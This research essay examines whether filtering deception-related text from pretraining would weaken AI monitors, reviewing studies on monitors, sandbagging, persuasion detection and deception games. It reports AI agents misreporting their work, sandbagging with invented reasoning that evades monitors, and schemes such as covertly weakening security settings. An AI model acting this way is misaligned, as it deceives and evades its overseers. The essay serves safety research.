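Checking claims against records probably depends least on having seen the filtered text. It mostly requires knowing what a test log means, keeping track of which version of a file an agent tested, and noticing when a claim goes further than the evidence. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, although the submitted file differed from every version that had been run. A monitor could catch this by comparing the files. A filter could still weaken this ability somewhat if it removed audits and fraud investigations,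 in which people check records with unusual care.

Inferring a motive or plan probably takes more than checking a report against the record. In *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but its record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The report also left out four tasks on which the agent's final version had become worse. The agent may have lost track of the scores, or it may have been hiding the damage, and the record would be the same in both cases. It would help a monitor to know whether the agent had looked at those scores shortly before it wrote the report, and whether its other omissions also made the work look better.

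Without training on text about liars, a monitor could still count how often errors across many reports make an agent's work look better or worse than it was. Honest mistakes should sometimes make the work look worse. In *AgentSWE*, however, all nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete, and the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Training that rewards agents for sounding successful could produce the same imbalance without any plan to deceive, so the count wouldn't establish the motive.

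Some of what a monitor needs to reason about motives would survive a deception filter. Stories about someone looking for their keys in the wrong drawer show that people can hold false beliefs, and accounts of surprise parties or feints in football show people creating false beliefs on purpose. Such text rarely shows someone with something to lose trying to maintain another person's false belief under questioning. A monitor trained only on the innocent cases might understand what a lie is but still be slow to suspect one.

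A monitor's ability to recognise known tactics depends most directly on whether it has seen a description of them. The prompt could include one, as it did with Yang and colleagues' list, but a list covers only the tactics its writers have thought of.

These parts look different in each of the main forms of deception.

| Form | Checking claims against records | Inferring a motive or plan | Recognising known tactics |
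|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Compare the agent's actions with its assignment | Work out why it would want less oversight | Spot a backdoor presented as maintenance |
| Sandbagging | Compare scores under different conditions | Decide whether a low score was deliberate | Spot reasoning invented to justify a wrong answer |
| Manipulative persuasion | Check the factual claims | Ask what the speaker gains | Spot loaded wording, false choices and changes of subject |

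### Scheming

Storf and colleagues selected prompts for their scheming monitors using only synthetic transcripts, which other models had generated from a short written definition of scheming. The monitors still picked up a useful signal in 7,500 transcripts from more realistic settings. Trying a range of simple prompts worked as well as more elaborate optimisation, and further optimisation made the monitors fit the synthetic examples too closely.

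So a definition and some invented examples can help a monitor a lot. But the monitor and the models that wrote the examples were all frontier models, presumably trained on a lot of text about deception. The definition may only have indicated which part of their knowledge to use. A filtered monitor would have much less knowledge to use with the definition.

Storf and colleagues also describe a problem that filtering could make worse. If the model used to screen out bad synthetic transcripts relies on the same signs as the monitor, it will discard the schemes it fails to recognise, which are the ones that would be most useful for the monitor. The researchers avoided this by giving the screening model the secret strategy each transcript was meant to contain, so it only had to confirm that the strategy was there. This would help a developer with filtered models only if the model that generates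 the strategies could produce good ones.

The test cases probably favoured checking the record of an AI's actions against its assignment. The secret tasks were deliberately egregious, such as forwarding sensitive emails to an outsider while scheduling a meeting. Scheduling a meeting doesn't require that, so a monitor could object to it without understanding why an AI would do it. A subtler schemer might take only actions that its assignment allowed, for instance by always choosing the weaker of two acceptable security settings. Each choice would pass a record check, and the pattern would look suspicious only to a monitor that guessed at the plan behind it. Filtering would probably hurt a monitor most on cases like this.

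### Sandbagging

Sandbagging may need the least deceptive text, because a developer can look for it in scores. Suppose a model answers 200 questions of equal difficulty in each of two conditions. It gets 80% right in ordinary use, but only 55% after reading that high scores will lead to restrictions. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 percentage points, so the 25-point gap is more than five standard errors wide and is very unlikely to be chance. Someone had to think of the right conditions to compare, but this could be a person, and the calculation would be the same whatever the monitor had read.

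A model can defeat such a comparison by scoring consistently low. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reviews auditing games in which one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to identify them. Methods that relied on accuracy failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated weaker ones.

Another method disturbs the model itself. Developers add random noise to its weights, which should make an honest model worse but may disrupt a sandbagging model's habit of holding back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) measured the effect with an improvement ratio,

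ξ = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise.

A model that scores 40% normally and 60% at its best noise level has a ratio of 1.5. The method sometimes found tasks on which a model could do better, but it was unreliable. It also couldn't distinguish sandbagging from benign under-elicitation, in which a model does badly because, for example, the prompt doesn't suit it. The ratio can rise by luck, because it uses the best result from many noisy runs.

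Scores can therefore show that a model is able to do better, but not whether it held back on purpose. A monitor that tries to infer the motive from the model's reasoning has a harder reading task. The *Option-Order* paper cites experiments in which frontier models sandbagged undetected by a reasoning monitor 16–36% of the time by making up false reasoning. Nobody has measured how a filtered monitor would compare, but it might do worse because it would have to suspect that a tidy but mistaken argument was meant to deceive.

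### Manipulative persuasion

Manipulation may not involve a false statement at all, so checking records helps less and recognising tactics matters more. Researchers have measured this by asking models to label persuasion techniques in news, speeches and social media posts. They usually report an F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of the model's labels that are right, with recall *R*, the share of real cases it finds:

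F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect labeller scores 1. One that finds half the cases, and is right half the time when it applies the label, scores 0.5.

Models do only moderately well on these tests. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if English and Arabic texts contained any of 23 propaganda techniques. Each score is the average of the F1 for texts with propaganda and the F1 for texts without it. On the English texts, GPT-5 scored 0.657 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.673 without training on the task, compared with 0.470 for a coin flip. A much smaller model, with seven billion parameters, scored 0.735 after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Scores generally fell when a model also had to name the technique or mark the exact words.

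GPT-5 and Gemini were presumably trained on vast amounts of propaganda and commentary on it, so broad training data alone doesn't make a good detector. The labelled examples helped more than the larger models' extra size and training data, which is mildly reassuring about filtering. But the small model's training data had not been filtered for deception either, so its fine-tuning may have built on what it had already learned. Some of the gain may also have come from learning what these particular annotators counted as each technique. The annotators agreed only moderately with the final labels on which passages used which technique.

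Models are worse at identifying some persuasion techniques than others. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) tested five models on Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian social media posts, again without training them on the task. F1 scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.50 for manipulative wording, such as loaded or exaggerated language, but only from 0.08 to 0.28 for distraction, which includes changing the subject and misrepresenting an opponent's argument.

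Readers can spot loaded words in the sentence itself, but to notice that a speaker has misrepresented an opponent, they have to remember what the opponent said. Piskorski and colleagues report that human annotators found such techniques hard for the same reason. Checking the claim "all tests passed" similarly requires the log. Distraction was also less common in the corpus, which tends to lower F1, and the models classified the text sentence by sentence, which may have hidden the context they needed. Several of the models were small or fairly old, and *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) finds that newer models generally label propaganda better.

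A deception filter could hardly remove persuasion from a corpus, because advertisements, campaign speeches and opinion columns are full of it. It would more easily remove the guides and exposés that name persuasive tactics and explain how they work. A monitor trained on the remaining text might have learned loaded language well but still classify it as a normal way to sell products or win votes.

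## Are good deceivers also good at detecting deception?

Better liars were also better lie detectors in two experiments on people, both from the same laboratory. Results from language models are mixed. In some deception games, the same models were best at both deceiving and detecting deception, but in another, the best deceivers were no better than weaker models at detection. If both abilities depend on the same skill, a filter that made the policy model worse at deceiving would also make the monitor worse at detecting deception. But a correlation between the two abilities is only weak evidence of a shared skill, because a generally capable person or model would tend to do well at both.

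### Lying and judging in the same group

Studies of lie detection usually show people recordings of strangers and pay little attention to how good the liars are. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) describes an experiment, the Deceptive Interaction Task, that measured how well the same people lied and detected lies. Fifty-one adults took part in groups of five or six strangers, after filling in a survey of their opinions on ten topics, such as whether to ban smoking in all public places. In each round, one person turned over a card that gave a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth, then argued for a false opinion or their real one for about 20 seconds. The others marked the statement as truth or lie. Everyone played both roles, and half of each person's statements were lies. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

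The researchers scored the judges with signal detection theory, which separates skill from a general tendency to trust or suspect. If *H* is the share of lies a judge calls lies, and *F* is the share of truths the judge wrongly calls lies, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and C = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. *H* is one minus the miss rate, and *F* is the false-positive rate. A judge who calls 60% of lies and 40% of truths lies has a d′ of 0.51. A judge who calls 60% of both lies has a d′ of zero, because the judge is suspicious but can't tell them apart. *C* measures the leaning towards one answer or the other.

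Speakers also received a d′, calculated from the other players' judgements of what they said. A high score means their lies were easy to tell from their truths, so good liars have low scores. The two d′ scores had a correlation of −0.348, so people who were better at spotting lies also tended to tell lies that were harder to spot.

Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, repeated the task with 75 adults and found a stronger correlation of −0.471. The standard 95% confidence intervals are about −0.57 to −0.08 for the first experiment and −0.63 to −0.27 for the second. These intervals treat the participants as independent, although people in the same group judged one another. The two papers share three authors. Two older studies, in which liars and judges did not interact, found no link.

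The link did not seem to come from general intelligence. In the first experiment, IQ, empathy and the ability to identify one's own emotions had no significant correlation with lying or detecting. The correlations with IQ were all below 0.184, but only 31 of the participants took the IQ test, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. In a group that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to count as significant, so even one as strong as the main result would have fallen just short.

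### Good liars and mediocre judges

People are poor lie detectors on average. Wright and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nearly 24,500 judgements, by the psychologists Bond and DePaulo, in which accuracy was about 54%. Guessing would give 50%. In the first experiment, judges were right 54.1% of the time and had an average d′ of 0.242. If a monitor did no better and its ratings followed bell curves, it would catch only about 2% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the second experiment, accuracy was 51.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

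A later meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that people differ more in how detectable their lies are than in how well they detect lies. They differ most in how credible they seem, whether or not they are lying. This makes a single skill behind both lying and detecting lies less plausible, since one would expect it to produce clear differences between judges as well as between liars. The judges in the 2015 experiment differed somewhat more than they would by chance. Each heard 64 statements, so guessing would give their accuracy a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points, and the actual figure was 9.4. But some of the extra spread may only reflect more transparent liars in some groups.

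That experiment also provides weak evidence that people can be better at lying without being better at detecting lies. People who considered lying more acceptable told lies that were harder to detect (r = −0.245), but were no better at detecting other people's lies (r = −0.022). Wright and colleagues suggest that such people may lie more often and get more practice. If so, the practice improved their lying but not their ability to detect lies. The correlation with lying ability is modest, though, and was one of many the researchers tested.

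It is also unclear how much the skill depends on cues a language model could read. Participants took longer to start speaking when they were about to lie (6.5 seconds, against 4.6 for the truth, in the first experiment), and in the second experiment this difference was smaller for better liars. A monitor that reads transcripts can't detect this delay. On the other hand, the participants were lying about their own opinions, which the judges had no way to check, whereas a monitor can usually compare an agent's claims with logs and files.

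In another meta-analysis, DePaulo and others examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that even those with some predictive value were too weak to be much use. Text about lying is unlikely to teach a model reliable signs that people haven't found. A deception filter would therefore remove a fair amount of unreliable advice along with any that is useful, so a monitor might lose less useful information than the amount of missing text suggests.

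### Games with hidden roles

Researchers often study deception in language models with games such as Mafia, Werewolf and Among Us. In these games, a few players secretly work against the rest, and everyone talks before voting on whom to expel. A model can play on either side, so researchers can compare how well it deceives with how well it detects deception by others.

In *Hoodwinked*, the game used in O'Gara (2023), players search a house for the key to get out while one of them secretly kills the others. After each murder, the survivors discuss it and vote on whom to banish. Four OpenAI models of the time played the killer and the innocent players in every combination, with 50 or 100 games for each. The table averages the results over opponents.

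| Model | Games in which others banished it as the killer | Games in which it banished the killer as the innocent players |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 52.5% | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 61.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.8% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.5% | 52.5% |

The two newer models did much better in both roles. But the GPT-3 models were much weaker in general, and would probably have done badly at any game that required following a conversation and remembering who was where.

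The games also show how a deceiver can persuade witnesses to disregard direct evidence. GPT-3 Curie players who were in the room during a murder voted for the killer 82% of the time without a discussion and 70% after one. GPT-3.5 witnesses always voted for the killer, with or without a discussion. For both models, discussion helped players who had not seen the murder. A monitor with access to an agent's log is in a similar position to the witnesses, so it needs to trust the log over the agent's explanation.

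Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, reached a different result with 18 models and 2,054 games. Each game had five crewmates, who try to finish a set of tasks, and two impostors, who try to kill them without being found out. The researchers gave every model one Elo rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate. Elo ratings come from chess, and the expected chance that an impostor rated *Rᵢ* beats crewmates with an average rating of *R꜀* is

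E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R꜀ − Rᵢ)/400)).

An impostor rated 200 points above the crewmates would win about 76% of the time. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering, had much higher ratings as impostors than the other models. As crewmates, the smaller and non-reasoning models were about as good as the frontier ones. In a separate set of 400 games between Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Phi-4 (15 billion), Llama 3.3 did better as the impostors and Phi-4 did better as the crewmates.

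On this evidence, deception improved across models without detection improving. But the design may have hidden some differences in detection. Each game randomly mixed models from the pool of 18, with five playing as crewmates and two as impostors. A good detector could easily lose because the other four crewmates voted badly, which would pull the crewmate ratings closer together than the impostor ratings.

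Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, avoided this problem by having one model play all the crewmates and another play all the impostors. They built a version of Among Us in Minecraft and tested 12 models that process both images and text, in 1,152 matches. Models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates, with a correlation of +0.71. With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.23 to 0.91, but it is entirely above zero.

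However, their crewmate win rate is a poor measure of detection, because crewmates can win either by voting out both impostors or by finishing their tasks. In a related set of 192 matches between copies of the same model, the crewmates won 105 times, but only seven of those wins came from votes. The same problem could affect the ratings in the earlier study, where crewmates could also win by finishing their tasks. Impostors don't have to be persuasive to win either. The three models with the most wins as impostors pretended to do tasks 6.6 times as often as the three with the fewest, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect good play in general. A model's score as a deceiver also depends on the software its opponents use. Changing only how the crewmates' software handled memory and planning cut GPT-4.1-mini's win rate as an impostor from 60% to 25%.

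### Scoring lies one at a time

A game can measure detection better if the players judge individual statements. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) did this in 100 eight-player games of Werewolf. After every statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players recorded whether they thought it was. The werewolves, who are the deceivers, won 70 games and the villagers' side won 10.

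The paper reports that players were right in 71–73% of the cases where they called a statement deceptive. Flagging statements at random would have been about as accurate, because the paper's table of judgements shows that about 72% of the judged statements were deceptive by the speakers' own account. According to the same table, players missed 43% of the deceptive statements and wrongly flagged 44% of the honest ones. Their suspicion scores separated deceptive statements from honest ones with values between 0.55 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

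The deception labels are doubtful because ordinary villagers, who have no secret role to hide, called 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, nearly as high a share as the werewolves' 56 of 74. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often players deceived. It doesn't name the model or compare several models, so it can't show whether models that deceive better also detect deception better.

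*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used a separate detector, which is closer to how a monitor works. GPT-4o played all ten parts in 35 games of Mafia, and GPT-4-Turbo read the transcripts and named the two players it thought were the mafia. It named at least one correctly in 52.3% of the transcripts, compared with 58.6% for transcripts of games between people. Random guessing would have given 37.8% and 40.3%, respectively. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o deceives better than people do.

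The evidence for this is weak. The gap of six percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about seven, even if one treats the several partial transcripts of each game as independent. The games also differed greatly, with GPT-4o writing about 269 messages per game at an average of 110 words, while people wrote about 73 at an average of six. And since only one model played and only one model judged, the study has a single number for both skills, so a low score could mean either that the deceivers were good or that the detector was bad.

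The detector often justified its choice by saying that a player's behaviour was typical of the mafia, such as deflecting suspicion onto others. Kao and colleagues take this as a sign that it relied on text about Mafia in its training data. That text seems to have been of limited help. In one game, the detector accused an innocent player of deflecting suspicion, although innocent players naturally do this too when accused. A monitor trained on text about deceptive tactics can recognise them, but it may also mistake innocent behaviour for deception.

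### When honest warnings meet distrust

A monitor can also fail by suspecting too much. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) measured a version of this failure in frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Four agents choose between four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't share it. The fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. One agent knows which room that is and can tell the others, stay silent or steer them into it. It has no instructions to deceive.

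Each of eight models played the informed agent in 49 games. They deceived the others in 73% of games overall, ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The study defines deception broadly enough to include saying nothing, so these figures measure how inclined each model was to deceive. A model that rarely deceived may have been able to.

In the games where the informed agent behaved honestly, about half of the other agents questioned its warning. Of the agents that questioned it, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 10%. Questioning a warning is reasonable, and the comparison doesn't prove that distrust caused the bad choices. But the distrust was mostly misplaced, since the researchers classed only one of the 392 games as a case where the informed agent misled others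 with a false statement about a room's safety or its own knowledge.

Models that deceived more were not consistently more suspicious. Claude Opus 5 deceived in every game and questioned 84% of honest warnings. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 90% of its games and questioned 65% of honest warnings, but GPT-5.6 Terra deceived in only 6% and questioned 60%. The game had no comparable set of false warnings, so it can't show whether more suspicious models are better at catching lies.

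In 88% of the games with an honest informed agent, at least one agent entered the death room. That fell to 0.4% when the researchers added one sentence telling all the agents that one of them knew where the room was. The agents also voiced less distrust. In this game, misplaced suspicion depended heavily on what the agents knew about their situation, which a developer can change through a monitor's prompt without changing its pretraining.

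Taken together, only three of the six studies compare several models in both roles, and they disagree.

| Study | Models and task | Deception score | Detection score | Do they rise together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Gara | Four GPT models; murder mystery | Avoids banishment as killer in 39–71% of games | Banishes killer in 30–57% of games | Yes, but only four models |
| Golechha and Garriga-Alonso | 18 models; text version of Among Us | Elo rating as impostor | Elo rating as crewmate | No; reasoning models gain mainly in deception |
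| Ahn and colleagues | 12 models; Among Us in Minecraft | Win rate as impostor | Win rate as crewmate | Yes, r = +0.71, but few wins may come from detection |
| Agarwal and colleagues | One unnamed setup; Werewolf | Werewolves win 70% of games | 43% miss rate, 44% false-positive rate | Not tested |
| Kao and colleagues | GPT-4o plays Mafia, GPT-4-Turbo judges | Detector finds neither mafia player in 47.7% of transcripts | Detector finds at least one in 52.3% | Not tested |
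| Casey and colleagues | Eight frontier models; choice of rooms | Deceives in 6–100% of games | Distrust of honest warnings only | Not tested; measures propensity |

### What a shared skill would and would not imply

General ability could produce the correlations without any skill specific to deception. If a model's success at deceiving correlates with its general ability at *a*, its success at detecting correlates with that ability at *b*, and the two have nothing else in common, then they will correlate with each other at *a* × *b*. If *a* and *b* are both 0.84, this gives 0.71, the figure that Ahn and colleagues found. They similarly conclude that the underlying model matters more than abilities specific to a role.

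Researchers could check this by removing the part of the correlation that general ability explains. The partial correlation is

r′ = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

where *r* is the original correlation between the two skills. If *r* is 0.71 and *a* and *b* are 0.7, the partial correlation is about 0.43, which would leave some room for a shared deception skill. Anyone with the win rates and a general test score for each of the 12 models could do this calculation, although 12 models would give only a rough answer.

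Filtering out deception text might barely affect a model's general ability. If general ability explains the correlation between deceiving well and detecting deception well, filtering could make a policy model worse at deceiving while a monitor trained on the same filtered text detects deception about as well as before. Filtering could also make the monitor worse at detection while the policy model deceives about as well as before.

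Even if deceiving and detecting deception rely on a shared skill, that wouldn't show that filtering weakens detection, because a model might learn the skill from text that the filter keeps, such as ordinary stories about mistaken beliefs. Models may also learn the two abilities from different texts, such as manipulation guides for deceiving and audit reports for detecting. A monitor may be able to recognise a trick that it couldn't carry out, just as many people can understand an accent that they couldn't imitate.

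Wright and colleagues offer the best argument on the other side. They speculate that people learn an implicit model of how deception works through practice or vigilance in everyday life, and could use it both to control their own behaviour and to judge other people's. Before post-training, a language model can learn only from its corpus. If its knowledge of deception works in the same way, removing deception-related text would weaken its ability both to deceive and to detect deception. This seems more plausible for recognising tactics than for checking claims against records.

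The result from Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggests a worse possibility for developers. Filtering pretraining data could weaken both the policy model's ability to deceive and the monitor's ability to detect deception. If reinforcement learning improves deception much more than detection, post-training could then restore only the ability to deceive. Their comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning causes the imbalance, because the reasoning models also differed from the others in size, age and developer.

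### What a causal test would vary

A causal test would change the training text and keep the model's size, the amount of training and the post-training the same. It should also vary text that teaches deceiving separately from text that teaches detecting, since comparing one filtered model with one unfiltered model would not show which kind of text mattered. This would require training models on at least four corpora. The table gives the pattern expected under each explanation.

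| Text removed | If one skill underlies both | If the skills are separate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline |
| Text from the deceiver's side, such as guides to manipulation | Both skills fall | Deceiving falls most |
| Text from the detector's side, such as investigations and exposés | Both skills fall | Detecting falls most |
| An equal amount of unrelated text | Little change in either | Little change in either |

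The corpus with unrelated text removed provides a control that the toxicity experiments lacked. The other text would be difficult to sort into material that teaches deception and material that teaches detection, because an exposé of a fraud usually explains how the fraud worked. If both skills declined only because the same documents taught both, the result would still matter to a developer, who has to filter such documents.

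Each model would then play both roles against the same fixed opponents. If two filtered models played each other, fewer successful lies could mean a worse liar or a better detector, and no change could mean that both had become worse. The test should also tell the models to deceive when they play the deceiver, because otherwise a model that had become less willing to lie would look like one that had become less able to. For detection, the researchers would compare miss rates at the same low false-positive rate, with honest players behaving awkwardly enough that a suspicious monitor might wrongly flag them.

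Researchers would need several training runs for each corpus and many games. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detector that catches 50% of lies from one that catches 45%, they would need to test each on about 1,560 lies, or fewer if both judged the same lies. The entire Mafia study had 35 games between language models.

Researchers could avoid the expense of pretraining a new model by changing one skill in an existing model and testing the other. Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned a model to detect deception better as a crewmate, and such a model could also play as an impostor. Casey and colleagues reduced deception by an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 86% of games to none by shifting its activations towards honesty, and the altered model could play an agent that receives warnings. If detection changed along with deception, the two skills would rely on some of the same mechanisms inside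 the model. But these models were already trained on text about deception, so the tests could not show how a model would perform if it had never been trained on such text.

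## Can a monitor learn after pretraining what its corpus left out?

A monitor can probably learn a good part of what its corpus left out, and in experiments on other skills this took surprisingly little text. But training on one kind of case sometimes did not improve performance on another, a serious limit for a monitor that has to catch unfamiliar deceptions. A developer could train the monitor further on the text that the filter removed, fine-tune it on labelled examples of deception, or put the missing knowledge in its prompt. They could also rely less on the monitor's reading and examine the policy model's internal activations. Nobody appears to have tried any of these on a model pretrained without text about deception, so the evidence comes from chess, programming and monitors with unfiltered training.

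### Withholding a skill from a chess model

A developer that filters a corpus can keep the removed documents. It could then train only a copy of the filtered model on them and use that copy as the monitor. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much a model loses when its training data omits a skill, and how much training brings the skill back. They studied chess, Othello, molecules written as strings of characters, nested brackets and web text, using models with up to 7 billion parameters.

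Marosi and Antal trained chess models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. On about 7% of boards, the side to move is in check, meaning its king is under attack and the rules allow only moves that end the attack. The researchers left these positions in the games but did not train the models to predict the replies, as in the loss masking that Rathi and Radford used on medical text. The training excluded every reply to check for some models and only a share for others. Marosi and Antal then measured king safety, which is the probability a model gives to legal replies, divided by its total probability for legal replies and moves that leave the king in danger.

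Comparing models at the same background loss, the average prediction error on everything except the withheld replies to check, separates the effect of missing examples from the model's general progress. A model with 9.7 million parameters whose training data kept 10% of these replies needed a background loss 0.40 nats (units of prediction error) lower to reach a king safety of 0.70 than a model whose data kept them all. Withholding the same proportion of random moves caused no delay, so the delay came specifically from losing the replies to check.

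### A formula for the delay

Let *f* be the share of the skill's examples that a model keeps. Marosi and Antal assume that the odds of a legal reply combine what the kept examples teach with what the rest of the corpus teaches:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0).

Here odds(1) belongs to a model that kept every example and odds(0) to one that kept none, at the same background loss. They define the corpus support, τ, by τ / (1 + τ) = odds(0) / odds(1). It measures how much the rest of the corpus contributes, relative to what the skill's own examples add. Substituting it into the first equation gives the loss in log odds:

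ln odds(f) − ln odds(1) = ln [(f + τ) / (1 + τ)].

Suppose a fully trained model gives legal replies a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If τ is 0.15, a model whose training data kept 10% of the examples gives them about 22% of those odds, or a probability of 66%. If τ is 0.015, the probability is about 50%. In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015 as the models' general predictions improved. If deception works similarly, a filtered monitor will fall further behind an unfiltered one as both improve.

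The formula predicted the losses of the thinned 9.7-million-parameter chess models with an average error of 0.039 in log odds, without fitting any parameter to them. It was also fairly accurate for capital cities in 7-billion-parameter models. But for six other skills the errors ranged from 0.26 to 1.7, and an error of 1.7 means the predicted odds were off by a factor of more than five. The formula described these skills well only after the researchers fitted parameters to each one, so nobody could use it yet to predict how much a deception filter would weaken a monitor.

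Related examples provided much of the corpus support. When Marosi and Antal also withheld positions where the king was safe but a careless move would expose it, the estimated support fell by 63%. Withholding random groups of positions lowered it by 19% or 33%. For deception, the related text might be stories about secrets, bluffing and mistaken beliefs. A filter that also removed those stories would leave a monitor with less related text to draw on when it later learned about deception.

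### What the models learned without examples

Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games in which no check occurs. They then showed each model the first check of an unseen game and looked at how it ranked the legal replies. These models ranked the human player's move first in 65–68% of games, almost as often as models with full training (68–71%).

The models without checks were worse than the fully trained models at telling which replies were legal. One test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, one legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. The models without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 65–78% of pairs, compared with 93–97% for the fully trained models. A model that had seen checks but never learned to predict the replies gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if its king had not been in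 check, compared with 2% for the fully trained model.

These models had learned which moves were good, but often failed to respond to the attack on the king. A filtered monitor might have a similar weakness. It might answer sensibly when asked whether a false report looks more like a lie or a mistake, but not consider lying unless someone raised the possibility. If so, a little training or a short prompt could help a lot.

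### The cost of restoring a skill

When Marosi and Antal put replies to check back into the training data of a 64-million-parameter chess model, it took the model less than a million tokens to shift a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check. A million tokens is 0.9% of what a new model needs to learn the skill from scratch. But the model's ranking of the legal replies didn't change.

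A control experiment suggests the models had already learned something about the real rule. The researchers scrambled the labels of the correct replies in a fixed way, creating an arbitrary rule that was just as hard to learn from scratch. Partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as to learn the real one.

| Withheld skill | Model parameters | Target | Tokens needed, compared with training from the start |
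|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to check | 9.7–431 million | 60% of probability on legal replies | 0.1–0.8% from the most advanced starting points, or 3–8% with a preparatory stage |
| Capital cities | 7 billion | Score of 0.20, against 0.33–0.39 for fully trained models | 1–2% from the latest starting point, 11–22% from the two before it; not reached from three earlier ones |
| Rust | 7 billion | Half the accuracy gap closed | 2.1% |
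| Astronomy, Rust or Chinese | 20–300 million | Half the accuracy gap closed | 1.9–7.5% of the subject's own tokens, in 11 of 12 models |

The experiment with Rust, a programming language, is the closest to filtering deception out of a web corpus. Marosi and Antal cut Rust documents to 3% of their usual share and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the filtered corpus. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. They then continued training the first model on the unfiltered corpus, and half of the gap closed after 9.4 million tokens. The second model needed 450 million tokens from the start of its training to reach the same accuracy.

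Only about 0.2% of that corpus was Rust, so the 9.4 million tokens included roughly 21,000 tokens of Rust. But the filter had already let through about 259,000 Rust tokens. With those counted, the filtered model needed 28% as much Rust text as the unfiltered one, a much smaller saving. The leak doesn't explain everything, since the smaller models in the last row of the table had read no documents that the researchers labelled as part of the withheld subject.

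The model also became better at writing Rust. After 500 million tokens, 37% of its sample programs compiled, up from 18%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model at the same point. This was a single run, and the filtered model had read only about 4 billion tokens before Rust text was added back, which is very little for its size.

Models need less training to learn filtered material later if some of it stayed in the corpus. Chess models whose corpus kept 3% of the moves made in reply to check later needed about a quarter as much training as models whose corpus kept none. A developer could leave a little deception text in the corpus for this reason, but that would also make it easier for the policy model to recover what the filter was meant to remove.

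How much text a model needs to learn what was filtered out also depends on the type of filter. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal required nearly nine times as many tokens as document filtering, and loss masking required about twice as many as document filtering. Larger models needed less text relative to their pretraining.

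Models may relearn some subjects more slowly. Marosi and Antal point out that EleutherAI's filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the biology they had missed. Those tokens equaled only 0.055% of the models' pretraining data, while the 9.4 million tokens in the Rust experiment equaled about 0.24% of that model's. The two experiments also measured different things, so the Rust result doesn't show that a model would regain knowledge of deception as easily.

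A model's poor score on a skill before retraining is a weak guide to how much training it will need to learn that skill. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that all scored close to the minimum on a withheld skill. Those scores predicted which model would relearn the skill with less training 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. An unfiltered model's score on the skill at the same background loss was a better predictor, getting the order right 85% of the time. A filtered monitor that fails every test of deception might therefore need a little retraining or a lot, and its developer would need an unfiltered model for comparison to estimate how much.

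### Why deception may be harder to restore

One chess experiment suggests that a few typical examples may not be enough to repair a monitor. A player can often answer a check by placing a piece between the attacker and the king, but not when the attacker is a knight, because knights jump. Marosi and Antal took a model trained without checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to knight checks. In new knight-check positions, the probability it assigned to legal moves rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%, as it did after training on the same number of ordinary moves. Training on blocks instead raised it to 89% in those positions.

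The test used one small model, a single run for each set of examples and only 92 positions that required a block. Still, learning one kind of reply didn't help with the other, even though both belong to the same skill under the same rules. False test reports and quietly weakened security settings have less in common, so a monitor trained on the first might learn nothing useful about the second.

Deception is also harder to identify in text than chess checks or Rust code. A program can find every check, and Rust has distinctive syntax, so the researchers knew fairly precisely what they had withheld. A deception filter would mostly catch blatant cases, so later training the monitor on the removed documents would teach it little about subtle ones.

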